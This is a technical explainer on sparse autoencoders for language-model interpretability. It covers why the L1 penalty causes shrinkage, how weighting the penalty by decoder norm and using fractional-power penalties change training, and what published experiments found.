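# Alternatives to the L1 sparsity penalty in sparse autoencoders

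## Sparse autoencoders, the L1 penalty and shrinkage

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct a larger network's internal activations by combining a few parts from a long list. The activations are the numbers that one layer of the larger network, such as a language model, computes for each token (a word or piece of a word), and they form a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. Interpreting these entries one at a time rarely works. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, with some interference between concepts.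 Researchers use SAEs to find these directions.

Each hidden unit of an SAE is called a latent. It has an activation $f$, which is zero or positive and depends on the input, and a fixed decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on a layer of 512 neurons. One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and no single neuron in the layer is comparably selective for Arabic.

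### Encoder, decoder and loss

The SAE works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes the activations of all the latents:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then adds up the decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by the activation of its latent:

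$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

With 4,096 decoder vectors and only 512 entries to match, there are endlessly many ways to rebuild any given $\mathbf{x}$ perfectly, and nearly all of them are meaningless. Something has to pick one out. The assumption behind SAEs is that most concepts are absent from most inputs (most text is not in Arabic), so the right decomposition should use few latents at a time. Training therefore minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over a large sample of activations:

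$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose strength is set by the coefficient $\lambda$. The standard penalty is L1, the sum of the activations. It works only if the decoder vectors can't grow while the activations shrink, so each decoder vector is usually constrained to length one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) writes the second term more generally as $\lambda S(\mathbf{f})$, where $S$ can be any function that is larger for less sparse decompositions. Most alternatives to L1 amount to a different choice of $S$.

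### Why L1 stands in for L0

Researchers want to reduce L0, the number of latents active on an input (usually reported as an average over many inputs), rather than the sum of the activations. Someone who wants to understand what the model is doing on a token has to look at every active latent, and the size of the activations matters much less.

L0 is hard to train on directly because its gradient is almost always zero. If a latent's activation falls from 1.50 to 1.49, the number of active latents stays the same. That number drops only when the latent switches off, and it drops in a single jump, so the gradient gives no direction for reducing L0. Searching for the best set of latents without gradients is also impractical, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of latents. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning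 for Language Model Interpretability*, note that minimising L0 exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

L1 avoids both difficulties. It has a slope of one for every active latent, so it pushes each one steadily towards zero and switches off those that contribute little to the reconstruction. It is also convex, so for a fixed decoder, the search for the best activations can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Statisticians have made the same substitution for decades, most famously in the Lasso, a regression method that uses an L1 penalty to select variables.

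But penalizing L1 is not equivalent to penalizing L0. If two latents have the same decoder vector, activating one at 2 or both at 1 gives the same reconstruction and the same L1, but L0 is one in the first case and two in the second. L1 therefore does nothing to discourage the duplicate. It also penalizes the size of activations, which L0 does not, and this causes shrinkage.

### Shrinkage with one latent

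Shrinkage is the systematic underestimation of the activations of active latents. The simplest possible SAE is enough to produce it. Let there be one latent whose decoder vector has length one, and let the input be a multiple $x$ of that vector, so that the correct activation is $x$. Write $\varphi(f)$ for the penalty on a single activation. The loss is then

$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda\varphi(f)$$

At the best positive value of $f$ the slope of this expression is zero: $-2(x - f) + \lambda\varphi'(f) = 0$. Rearranging gives

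$$f = x - \frac{\lambda\,\varphi'(f)}{2}$$

The activation falls short of the true value by half of $\lambda$ times the slope of the penalty at that activation. The height of the penalty does not appear. A penalty can cost a great deal and cause no shrinkage, provided that it is flat where the active latents sit. (Height does matter for whether the latent should be active at all. With penalties that are not convex, one has to compare the loss at the solution above with the loss at $f = 0$ and keep the smaller.)

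For L1 the slope is one everywhere, so $f = x - \lambda/2$ when $x$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and $f = 0$ otherwise. With $x = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the running example for comparing penalties, L1 gives 1.50. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same toy case with a true value of 1, where the SAE outputs one half even though a perfect reconstruction is available. The amount lost is constant, so weak activations suffer most in proportion:

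| True value $x$ | Activation under L1, $\lambda = 1$ | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 25% |
| 10 | 9.50 | 5% |

In a real SAE, the result holds only approximately because the encoder cannot set each activation freely. Also, when decoder vectors overlap, other latents can make up part of the reconstruction lost when one latent's activation shrinks.

Two penalties with the same $\lambda$ are not necessarily equally strong. Replacing $\varphi(f) = f$ with $\varphi(f) = \sqrt{f}$ makes the penalty ten times larger for an activation of 0.01 and half as large for an activation of 4, so which penalty is stronger depends on the size of the activations. Even for L1 alone, the effect of $\lambda$ depends on whether each term of the loss is summed or averaged. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector but sum the L1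 term over the latents. For a vector of 512 entries, this changes the shrinkage from $\lambda/2$ to $256\lambda$. The running example shows how the shape of a penalty affects an active latent, but it cannot rank penalties, because in practice researchers adjust $\lambda$ for each one until the SAE reaches the sparsity they want.

### How researchers measure an SAE

To detect shrinkage in a trained SAE, where nobody knows the true activations, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in the paper on gated SAEs, introduced the relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$. It is the number by which one should divide all of the SAE's reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the inputs:

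$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}/\gamma' - \mathbf{x}\|^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{\mathbf{x}} \cdot \mathbf{x}]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. A value of one means no overall bias, and a value below one means the reconstructions are too small. If the one-latent SAE always reconstructs 2 as 1.50, then $\gamma = 2.25/3 = 0.75$. Comparing the length of the reconstruction with the length of the input would show shrinkage even where there is none, because an imperfect reconstruction with no bias in scale still has a smaller mean squared length than the input, by exactly the reconstruction error. In the same paper's tests on activations from a one-layer language model, $\gamma$ was below one for SAEs with an L1 penalty and fell further as $\lambda$ rose, as the formula predicts. Because $\gamma$ is a single number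 for the whole SAE, a value near one is compatible with some latents being too small and others too large.

Loss recovered measures how much of the language model's performance survives when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations. Let CE be the model's average prediction error on a body of text (its cross-entropy loss). Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}}$$

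where $CE_{\text{zero}}$ is the error when zeros replace the activations. A perfect SAE scores 100% and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%. The trouble is the floor. Zeroing the main stream of activations wrecks a language model so thoroughly that even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give a striking case from OpenAI's GPT-4. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Differences of a percentage point near the top of the scale can thus be large.

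A higher $\lambda$ gives a sparser SAE and a worse reconstruction, so measuring sparsity and reconstruction at a single $\lambda$ tells us little about a training method. Researchers therefore train a series of SAEs at different values of $\lambda$ and plot reconstruction quality (squared error or loss recovered) against L0. A method's Pareto frontier is the best reconstruction it reaches at each level of sparsity, and one method beats another on this test if its frontier is better at every level. The test can mislead in extreme cases. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible input its own latent, and so reconstruct perfectly with one active latent while explaining nothing.

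A dead latent never activates over some large sample, whose size varies between papers. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million activation vectors at their batch size. Dead latents waste capacity. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in some of the runs by Gao and colleagues. A dense latent is active on a large share of inputs, which *Jumping Ahead* defines as more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents may also be a problem, because such frequent activation is hard to reconcile with the idea that each latent stands for a specific concept that is absent from most inputs.

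### What is in dispute

Researchers agree that the slope of the L1 penalty causes shrinkage, but disagree about whether it is the only cause. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, isolated the penalty's effect in a toy model by keeping each SAE's choice of active latents and refitting only their sizes. The L1 SAE's activations rose by 22.5% on average, while those of a TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and needs no penalty, did not change. *Jumping Ahead* describes another cause, the ReLU. A latent often receives a small positive signal on inputs where its concept is absent. A ReLU encoder can remove these false activations only by lowering the latent's offset, which lowers its correct activations by the same amount. If this accounts for much of the shrinkage, a flatter penalty on an ordinary ReLU encoder will fix only some of it.

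The evidence against the L1 penalty is weaker for dead latents, which almost never activate. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggested that these latents never learned a useful direction, so training pushes them down each time they do activate. A penalty with a steep slope near zero would plausibly make this worse. But in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identical TopK SAEs with no sparsity penalty and got almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 but 72% on the protein model AlphaFold3. They trace the deaths to the models' activations. When the average activation is large compared with the variation around it, many latents are dead before training starts. Subtracting the average first cut the initial share on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. *Aligned Training* (2026)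 also points to a cause other than the penalty. Standard ReLU SAEs in its experiments had about 20% dead latents, and a constraint on the training process brought the share close to zero for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

It is unclear whether dense latents are a fault. *Jumping Ahead* found more of them in TopK SAEs and in SAEs with a direct L0 penalty than in gated SAEs, which keep an L1 term, and found that they tend to be harder to interpret. The larger number looks like a side effect of dropping L1. But Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many dense latents reflect something real in the language model, such as a token's position or part of speech. If they are right, a penalty that removes dense latents may be removing information.

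Researchers disagree most about whether fixing these problems gives better latents. The gated SAE decides which latents are active separately from how large they are, and applies L1 only to the first decision. It brought $\gamma$ to about one and needed roughly half as many active latents as an ordinary L1 SAE for a comparable reconstruction. Freezing the ordinary SAE's directions and correcting only the sizes of its activations also removed the shrinkage, but closed only a small part of the gap. Most of the gain must therefore have come from better directions, which suggests that L1 does most of its harm by worsening the directions learned in training, and rescaling the activations later can't fix that. It is less clear whether gated latents are easier for people to interpret. In a blinded comparison, human raters scored them 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence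 interval from 0 to 0.26.

There is also some evidence that an L1 penalty makes an SAE's most influential latents more consistent across training runs. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points. Only 6.4% of the 50 latents with the most influence on the model's predictions reappeared in other runs. Adding an L1 term to the loss raised this to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. They argue that most of the variance in these activations lies along one direction, which a TopK SAE can reconstruct from many different sets of latents whose other components cancel out. Such sets need larger total activations, so a penalty on activation size rules many of them out. With the L1 term, 73% of the top 50 latents were still partly aligned with that direction, so the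 penalty made the most influential latents repeatable without replacing most of them with latents for other content.

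## Weighting the L1 penalty by decoder norm

The L1 penalty depends on the activations but not on the decoder vectors, so training can lower it without changing the reconstruction or making the activations sparser. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of length 1. It adds 2 units of its direction to the reconstruction, and its penalty is $2\lambda$. Halving the activation and doubling the decoder vector still adds $1 \times 2 = 2$ units and leaves L0 the same, but it reduces the penalty to $\lambda$. Repeating this until the activation has been halved ten times reduces the penalty to about $0.002\lambda$.

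Rescaling a latent's weights can lower the L1 penalty without changing the SAE's reconstruction. Dividing the latent's encoder weights and bias by a number $c > 1$ divides its activation by $c$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z/c) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)/c$. Multiplying its decoder vector by $c$ then restores its original contribution to the reconstruction. In their paper on gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues give this as the reason for constraining decoder norms during training.

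Without a constraint on decoder norm, lengthening a latent's decoder vector has the same effect as lowering $\lambda$ for that latent. Write $a = f\|\mathbf{d}\|$ for the amount the latent adds to the reconstruction. The plain L1 penalty is then $\lambda a / \|\mathbf{d}\|$, so in the one-latent example the best contribution is $x - \lambda/(2\|\mathbf{d}\|)$. With $x = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, that is 1.50 for a decoder vector of length one, 1.75 for length two and 1.95 for length ten. Longer vectors reduce the shrinkage, but they also weaken the pressure towards sparsity. At length ten the latent switches on for any true value above 0.05, instead of 0.5. In the limit, the SAE is an ordinary autoencoder with no penalty for using many latents.

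Gradient descent moves the weights toward this loophole. When the latent reconstructs 2 as 1.50, it leaves an error of 0.5 along its decoder vector, which a longer vector would reduce. The slope of the squared error with respect to the vector's length is $-2 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 = -1.5$, which is $-\lambda f$. Shrinkage therefore pushes the decoder vector to grow whenever the latent is active.

### Unit-length decoder vectors

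The first fix was to hold every decoder vector at length one. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, describe the usual procedure, which takes two operations per training step. Before the optimiser acts, the training code removes the part of the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ that is parallel to the decoder vector:

$$\mathbf{g} \leftarrow \mathbf{g} - (\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

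The remaining component is at right angles to the vector, so a small step along it mostly turns the vector but also makes it slightly longer (a step of 0.1 takes the length from 1 to about 1.005). These increases add up over a long run, so the code rescales the vector to length one after each optimiser step.

With plain gradient descent, removing the parallel part of the gradient would hardly matter. Costa and Tolooshams show that rescaling alone has the same effect, to first order in the step size. Removal matters more with Adam, the usual optimiser for SAEs, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients have been large. Rescaling undoes the lengthening of the decoder vector each time, but the parallel part recurs throughout training, stays in Adam's averages and distorts the steps that change the vector's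 direction. Removing it before it reaches Adam avoids this, and Costa and Tolooshams cite earlier experiments at Anthropic in which doing so gave a small but consistent improvement.

Many researchers still train SAEs this way. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, used both operations, as did *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). Gao and colleagues removed the parallel gradient even for TopK SAEs, which have no penalty to exploit. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) instead builds the constraint into the decoder, which divides each stored vector by its length before using it. The stored vectors can therefore have any length without affecting the output, so the gradient is automatically at right angles to each of them.

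### A penalty that ignores rescaling

In April 2024, Tom Conerly, Adly Templeton and colleagues proposed changing the penalty so that the constraint would be unnecessary. Their note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

Halving an activation of 2 and doubling its decoder vector now changes the cost from $2 \times 1$ to $1 \times 2$, which gains nothing. The same holds for any $c > 0$:

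$$\frac{f_i}{c}\,\|c\,\mathbf{d}_i\| = f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{f_i}{c}\,(c\,\mathbf{d}_i) = f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Rescaling changes neither the penalty nor the reconstruction, so the whole loss stays the same. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al.) therefore calls this penalty the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty, or RI-L1.

The same algebra shows that the weighted penalty does not remove shrinkage. Setting $c = 1/\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ for each latent gives every decoder vector length one. Each activation becomes $f_i' = f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, and the penalty becomes $\lambda\sum_i f_i'$, which is ordinary L1. (A decoder vector of length zero can't be rescaled, but its latent adds nothing to the reconstruction.) Every SAE trained with the weighted penalty therefore corresponds to one with unit-length decoder vectors, the same reconstructions and the same loss under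 ordinary L1, so the two methods have the same best solutions up to this rescaling. In the running example, the latent contributes 1.50 instead of 2, whether its decoder vector has length 0.1, 1 or 10.

After training, Anthropic converts each SAE to an equivalent one with unit-length decoder vectors to simplify analysis. Some such step is needed because raw activations are no longer comparable across latents. A latent with an activation of 0.2 and a long decoder vector may contribute more to the reconstruction than one with an activation of 5 and a short vector. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used the same penalty for SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and defined a latent's activation as $f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ from the start.

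Weighting the penalty does change the path that training takes. In the one-latent example, at the best activation, the squared error still pushes the decoder vector to grow, with slope $-\lambda f$, but the weighted penalty now pushes it to shrink, with slope $+\lambda f$, so the two cancel exactly. The vector's length no longer grows without bound, so the training code doesn't have to project gradients or rescale vectors, and Adam uses the true gradient of the loss.

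The April 2024 note lists shrinkage as something still to improve, and says that an adjustment after training might help. Minimising the same loss more thoroughly would not fix shrinkage, because the shrunken activations minimise that loss. For example, with $x = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the correct activation of 2 gives a loss of $0 + 2 = 2$, while the shrunken activation of 1.5 gives $0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75$.

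### The April 2024 recipe and its results

The new penalty was one part of a longer training recipe, but its developers believed it was their most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*. The encoder no longer subtracts the decoder's offset $\mathbf{b}_d$ from its input. The decoder vectors start in random directions with a fixed length between 0.05 and 1, and the encoder matrix starts as the transpose of the decoder matrix. A single constant scales the whole dataset so that the average activation vector has length $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is its number of entries. This is meant to give a value of $\lambda$ the same meaning for models of different sizes. At the start of training, $\lambda$ rises gradually to its final value, which is 5 by default. Adam's learning rate defaults to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and falls to zero over the last fifth of training. The training code also clips large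 gradients.

The note reports nine runs on small language models, with three values of $\lambda$ at each of three sites: the neurons of a one-layer model, the neurons in one layer of a four-layer model, and that model's residual stream, the main stream of activations that runs from layer to layer. Each SAE had 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps of 4,096 activation vectors, or about 820 million vectors in all. Five of the runs show the pattern:

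| Site | $\lambda$ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, neurons | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, neurons | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| One-layer model, neurons | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, neurons | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |

In the one-layer model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut the number of active latents by a factor of five and more than quadrupled the error. The sparsest run, on the residual stream with $\lambda = 10$, used 8.7 latents per input and recovered 83.9% of the loss. At $\lambda = 5$, L0 ranged from 33 to 70 between sites, so scaling the data did not make a given $\lambda$ produce the same sparsity at every site.

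Less than 1% of the latents were dead at the end of training, meaning they did not activate over 10 million samples. The team did this without resampling, the earlier practice of periodically giving dead latents new starting weights. It also reported scaling to millions of latents without trouble, whereas large SAEs trained with the previous recipe often had higher loss, many dead latents or many near-duplicates.

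These results support the recipe as a whole more strongly than they support the penalty. The table has no runs with the old recipe, so it doesn't show how much the new one improved on it. The team also changed several things at once and acknowledged that it had not tested the effect of every change separately. The low share of dead latents could be due as much to the new starting weights or the gradual increase in $\lambda$ as to weighting the penalty by decoder norm.

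Later work suggests that weighting the penalty by decoder norm is not enough to prevent dead latents. The standard ReLU SAEs in *Aligned Training* used this penalty, and about 20% of their latents were dead. They had only 4,096 latents, which should have made dead latents easier to avoid, but they trained on 50 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the data in Anthropic's runs. Anthropic's larger SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet also had far more dead latents than the small ones in the April note.

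The way the team chose its recipe is a further reason for caution. The team generally adopted a change if it consistently lowered the training loss by at least 1%, or if it simplified the method at about the same loss. Comparisons based on L0 were difficult because L0 could be unstable between runs. The team acknowledges that a low loss is not the ultimate goal. Loss is an especially poor guide to shrinkage because it includes the L1 term. A change that restored activations to their correct size could raise the loss, as in the example above, and fail the team's test.

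### Gated SAEs without resampling

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a closer comparison for gated SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. They trained two versions on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, each with about 131,000 latents and 8 billion tokens of data. The original version used an L1 penalty, unit-length decoder vectors and resampling of dead latents. The other used the weighted penalty, decoder vectors of any length and no resampling. The two had similar reconstruction quality at a given sparsity. At one of the three layers tested, around 40% of the original version's latents were dead despite resampling. The version with the weighted penalty did not need resampling to avoid dead latents.

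Both versions started with the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and increased $\lambda$ gradually, so neither of these explains the difference. The result is therefore better evidence for the weighted penalty than the April note, but it still doesn't isolate the penalty, because the new version also started the decoder vectors at length 0.1 instead of 1. This may matter because Adam moves each weight by an amount that depends little on the size of the gradient, so a vector of length 0.1 can turn roughly ten times as fast as one of length 1. A latent that starts in a useless direction would then have a better chance of reaching a useful one before it dies. An experiment that varied only the starting length would show whether it explains the difference.

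The team also had to change the gated SAE's auxiliary loss. This term measures the error in a second reconstruction, built from the values that decide which latents are active. The original version uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the term's gradient doesn't update the decoder. The new version unfreezes the decoder in this term. A likely reason is that the weighted penalty pushes decoder vectors to be shorter, as described earlier, and the error in this second reconstruction can counteract that only if its gradient reaches the decoder.

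### Which other penalties have the loophole

Replacing L1 with a flatter penalty doesn't close the loophole. Take an Lp penalty with $p = 1/2$, which charges $\sqrt{f}$, or a tanh penalty, which charges $\tanh(f)$ and levels off at one. Both still fall to zero as the activation does, so an SAE can still avoid them by making its activations tiny and its decoder vectors long. Each row of the following table describes the same contribution of 2 to the reconstruction:

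| Activation | Decoder norm | L1 | $\sqrt{f}$ | $\tanh(f)$ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

L0 stays at one in every row, because dividing a positive activation by $c$ never makes it zero. This also holds for JumpReLU, an activation function that outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged, if the threshold is also divided by $c$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept decoder vectors at length one when they trained JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty. They later found that dropping the constraint did not change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, although they had not fully explored the other consequences.

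For Lp and tanh, researchers can either keep the unit-length constraint or weight the penalty by decoder norm, as with L1. The weight has to go inside the function, giving $(f\|\mathbf{d}\|)^p$ or $\tanh(f\|\mathbf{d}\|)$, so that the penalty depends only on the latent's contribution. Putting the weight outside would reverse the loophole for Lp. With a penalty of $\|\mathbf{d}\|\sqrt{f}$, doubling the activation and halving the decoder vector multiplies the penalty by $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$, so training would drive the activations up without limit.

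## Powers below one, fixed and annealed

Weighting the L1 penalty by decoder norm leaves its slope at one for every active latent, so it leaves the shrinkage as well. An Lp penalty changes the slope. It raises each activation to a power $p$ between zero and one before adding them up:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})^p$$

The sum of $f^p$ over the latents is L1 at $p = 1$. As $p$ approaches zero, $f^p$ approaches one for every positive activation and stays at zero for an inactive latent, so the sum approaches L0, which researchers want to minimise. A power between zero and one is closer to L0 than L1 is, and unlike L0 it has a usable gradient at every positive activation.

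The slope of the penalty is $p f^{p-1}$, which is very steep near zero and falls as the activation grows. For $p = 1/2$ it is 5 at an activation of 0.01, 1 at 0.25 and only 0.25 at 4. With the same $\lambda$, a square-root penalty therefore pushes activations below 0.25 down harder than L1 does, and larger ones more gently. (The calculations below assume decoder vectors of length one, which rules out the rescaling loophole.)

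### The running example with a square root

With $p = 1/2$, $\lambda = 1$ and a true value of 2, the shrinkage formula becomes

$$f = 2 - \frac{1}{4\sqrt{f}}$$

The activation appears on both sides, but repeated substitution solves the equation quickly. Starting from 2, the right-hand side gives 1.82 and then 1.81, where it settles. The latent falls short by 0.19, against 0.50 under L1. A lower power shrinks large activations even less:

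| True value $x$ | L1 | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 9.50 | 9.92 | 9.98 |

In the row for 0.9, L1 keeps the latent on at 0.40, while the two lower powers switch it off, even though they keep most of a true value of 1. This happens because the best activation under an Lp penalty with p below one jumps from zero to a positive value instead of rising smoothly.

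To find the jump, compare the best positive activation with $f = 0$, where the loss is $x^2$. The two are equally good when $(x - f)^2 + \lambda f^p = x^2$, which simplifies to

$$f + \lambda f^{p-1} = 2x$$

The best positive activation also has to satisfy the slope condition, $2f + \lambda p f^{p-1} = 2x$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

$$f^{\,2-p} = \lambda(1-p)$$

For $p = 1/2$ and $\lambda = 1$, this gives $f \approx 0.63$ and $x \approx 0.94$, so the best activation is zero for true values up to about 0.94 and jumps to 0.63 just above that. With $p = 0.2$, the jump comes at 0.99 and goes to 0.88. In the L0 limit, it comes at 1 and goes to 1, with no shrinkage.

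The comparison at $x = 2$ favors L1, because at the same $\lambda$ L1 switches the latent on at a smaller value than the square root does. Raising $\lambda$ for L1 to 1.89 makes both penalties switch the latent on at 0.94. L1 then turns a true value of 2 into 1.06, while the square root still gives 1.81.

Unlike L1, powers below one also discourage duplicate latents. If two latents have the same decoder vector, a square-root penalty is 1.41 when one latent has an activation of 2 and the other is off, but 2 when both have an activation of 1. The L1 penalty is 2 in both cases. In the discussion under *Sparsify* (2024), an interpretability research agenda, its author Lee Sharkey gave this as a reason to prefer powers below one. In toy data, an SAE trained with L1 can end up with several latents pointing in exactly the same direction, and Sharkey saw nothing in the reconstruction error that would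 separate them.

### Why lower powers are harder to train

The jump happens because the Lp penalty with $p < 1$ is not convex. For a fixed decoder, the loss has a single minimum under L1 but can have two local minima under this penalty, one at the best positive activation and one at zero. The minimum at zero exists however large the true value is, because the slope of $f^p$ is infinite there.

Suppose the true value is 2 and the latent's current activation is 0.01. Under L1 with $\lambda = 1$, the slope of the loss is $-3.98 + 1 = -2.98$, so gradient descent raises the activation. Under the square-root penalty, the slope is $-3.98 + 5 = 1.02$, so gradient descent lowers the activation to zero, even though the best value is 1.81. The activation grows to 1.81 only if it starts above about 0.016, and below that the latent switches off.

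That range is narrow, but the ridge between the valleys gets higher as the power falls, so where training starts matters more as the penalty gets closer to L0. At a true value of 2, the loss at $f = 0$ is 4. The ridge rises above that by 0.06 for $p = 1/2$ and by 0.38 for $p = 0.2$, and its height approaches 1 as $p$ approaches zero.

This is a particular concern early in training, when decoder vectors point in poor directions and even a potentially useful latent may activate only weakly. Another participant in the discussion of *Sparsify* had seen instability with powers below one in toy models of superposition, and passed on a similar explanation. If a latent's direction is slightly wrong, it overlaps a little with inputs it should ignore, and the exploding gradient near zero might kill the latent instead of just removing the overlap.

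The ordinary ReLU encoder causes a separate problem that better optimisation can't solve. In the one-latent example, the best activation under L1 is $x - 0.5$ wherever that is positive, and a ReLU encoder can produce this function exactly with an offset of $-0.5$. The best activation under the square root has a jump, but a ReLU encoder's output is continuous. As the true value rises, the encoder has to pass through the activations between 0 and 0.63, which are never the best choice. An Lp penalty on a ReLU encoder therefore gives less benefit than the table shows. *Jumping Ahead* makes a version of this argument, that the ReLU is itself a cause of shrinkage, and its JumpReLU has the jump that a ReLU lacks.

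### The square-root experiment

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, tried a fixed power of one half on a real language model. They were motivated by weak activations that were hard to interpret. One of their latents responded mostly to apostrophes, but its weakest activations fell on many unrelated tokens. When 20 latents were active on a token, the strongest five or so made a decent amount of sense and the rest made less and less.

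They first tried deleting the weak activations after training. The simplest of their four rules, setting every activation below one global threshold to zero, worked best. It could halve L0 while raising the language model's cross-entropy by only about 0.08, but it also raised the squared error. The weak activations mattered about as much for the language model's predictions as for the reconstruction, so they were not just noise that the SAE had fitted.

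The alternative was to discourage weak activations during training. Lucia Quirke had already trained SAEs with a penalty on the square root of each activation, and got the impression that these SAEs had fewer uninterpretable weak activations. Riggs and Brinkmann compared square-root SAEs with L1 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They trained the SAEs on 400 million tokens, with four times as many latents as residual-stream dimensions, and did not use resampling or any similar remedy for dead latents.

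The square-root penalty gave a better trade-off between L0 and the language model's cross-entropy than L1 over most of the range, but became worse at an L0 of around 15. Its reconstructions also had more accurate directions and lower squared error. The most striking change was in their length, which was much closer to that of the original activations.

A flatter penalty should have this last effect, but a lower error also makes reconstructions longer. The post does not report $\gamma$, which would distinguish these two causes. It reports that the median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43 in a small sample of inputs. This is consistent with less shrinkage, but removing weak activations would also raise the median.

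The square root left more latents active on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens, a drawback because Anthropic's researchers had found such latents to be mostly uninterpretable. But Riggs and Brinkmann computed these statistics on only 100,000 tokens, where a latent at the cutoff is active about once, so their count doesn't separate rare latents from dead ones.

They then applied a second square root, which makes the power one quarter, and the results were worse than with one. The higher ridge between the two valleys is a plausible reason, since training used the low power from the first step. They suspected that the scale of the penalty might matter as well, and suggested replacing $\sqrt{f}$ with $\sqrt{0.1f}$ to concentrate the pressure on smaller activations. This would change nothing except the strength of the penalty:

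$$\lambda\sqrt{0.1 f} = 0.32\,\lambda\sqrt{f}$$

The same is true of any power, because $(cf)^p = c^p f^p$, so an Lp penalty has no built-in activation size at which it changes from steep to flat. Researchers can tune only $p$ and $\lambda$.

The experiment covers one layer of a very small model. Most of the test text began in the middle of a document, which this version of Pythia handles badly, so cross-entropy was about 5.0 instead of the normal 3.5. When a reader questioned this, Riggs and Brinkmann reported that SAEs trained on another version of Pythia-70M had similar accuracy in direction and length.

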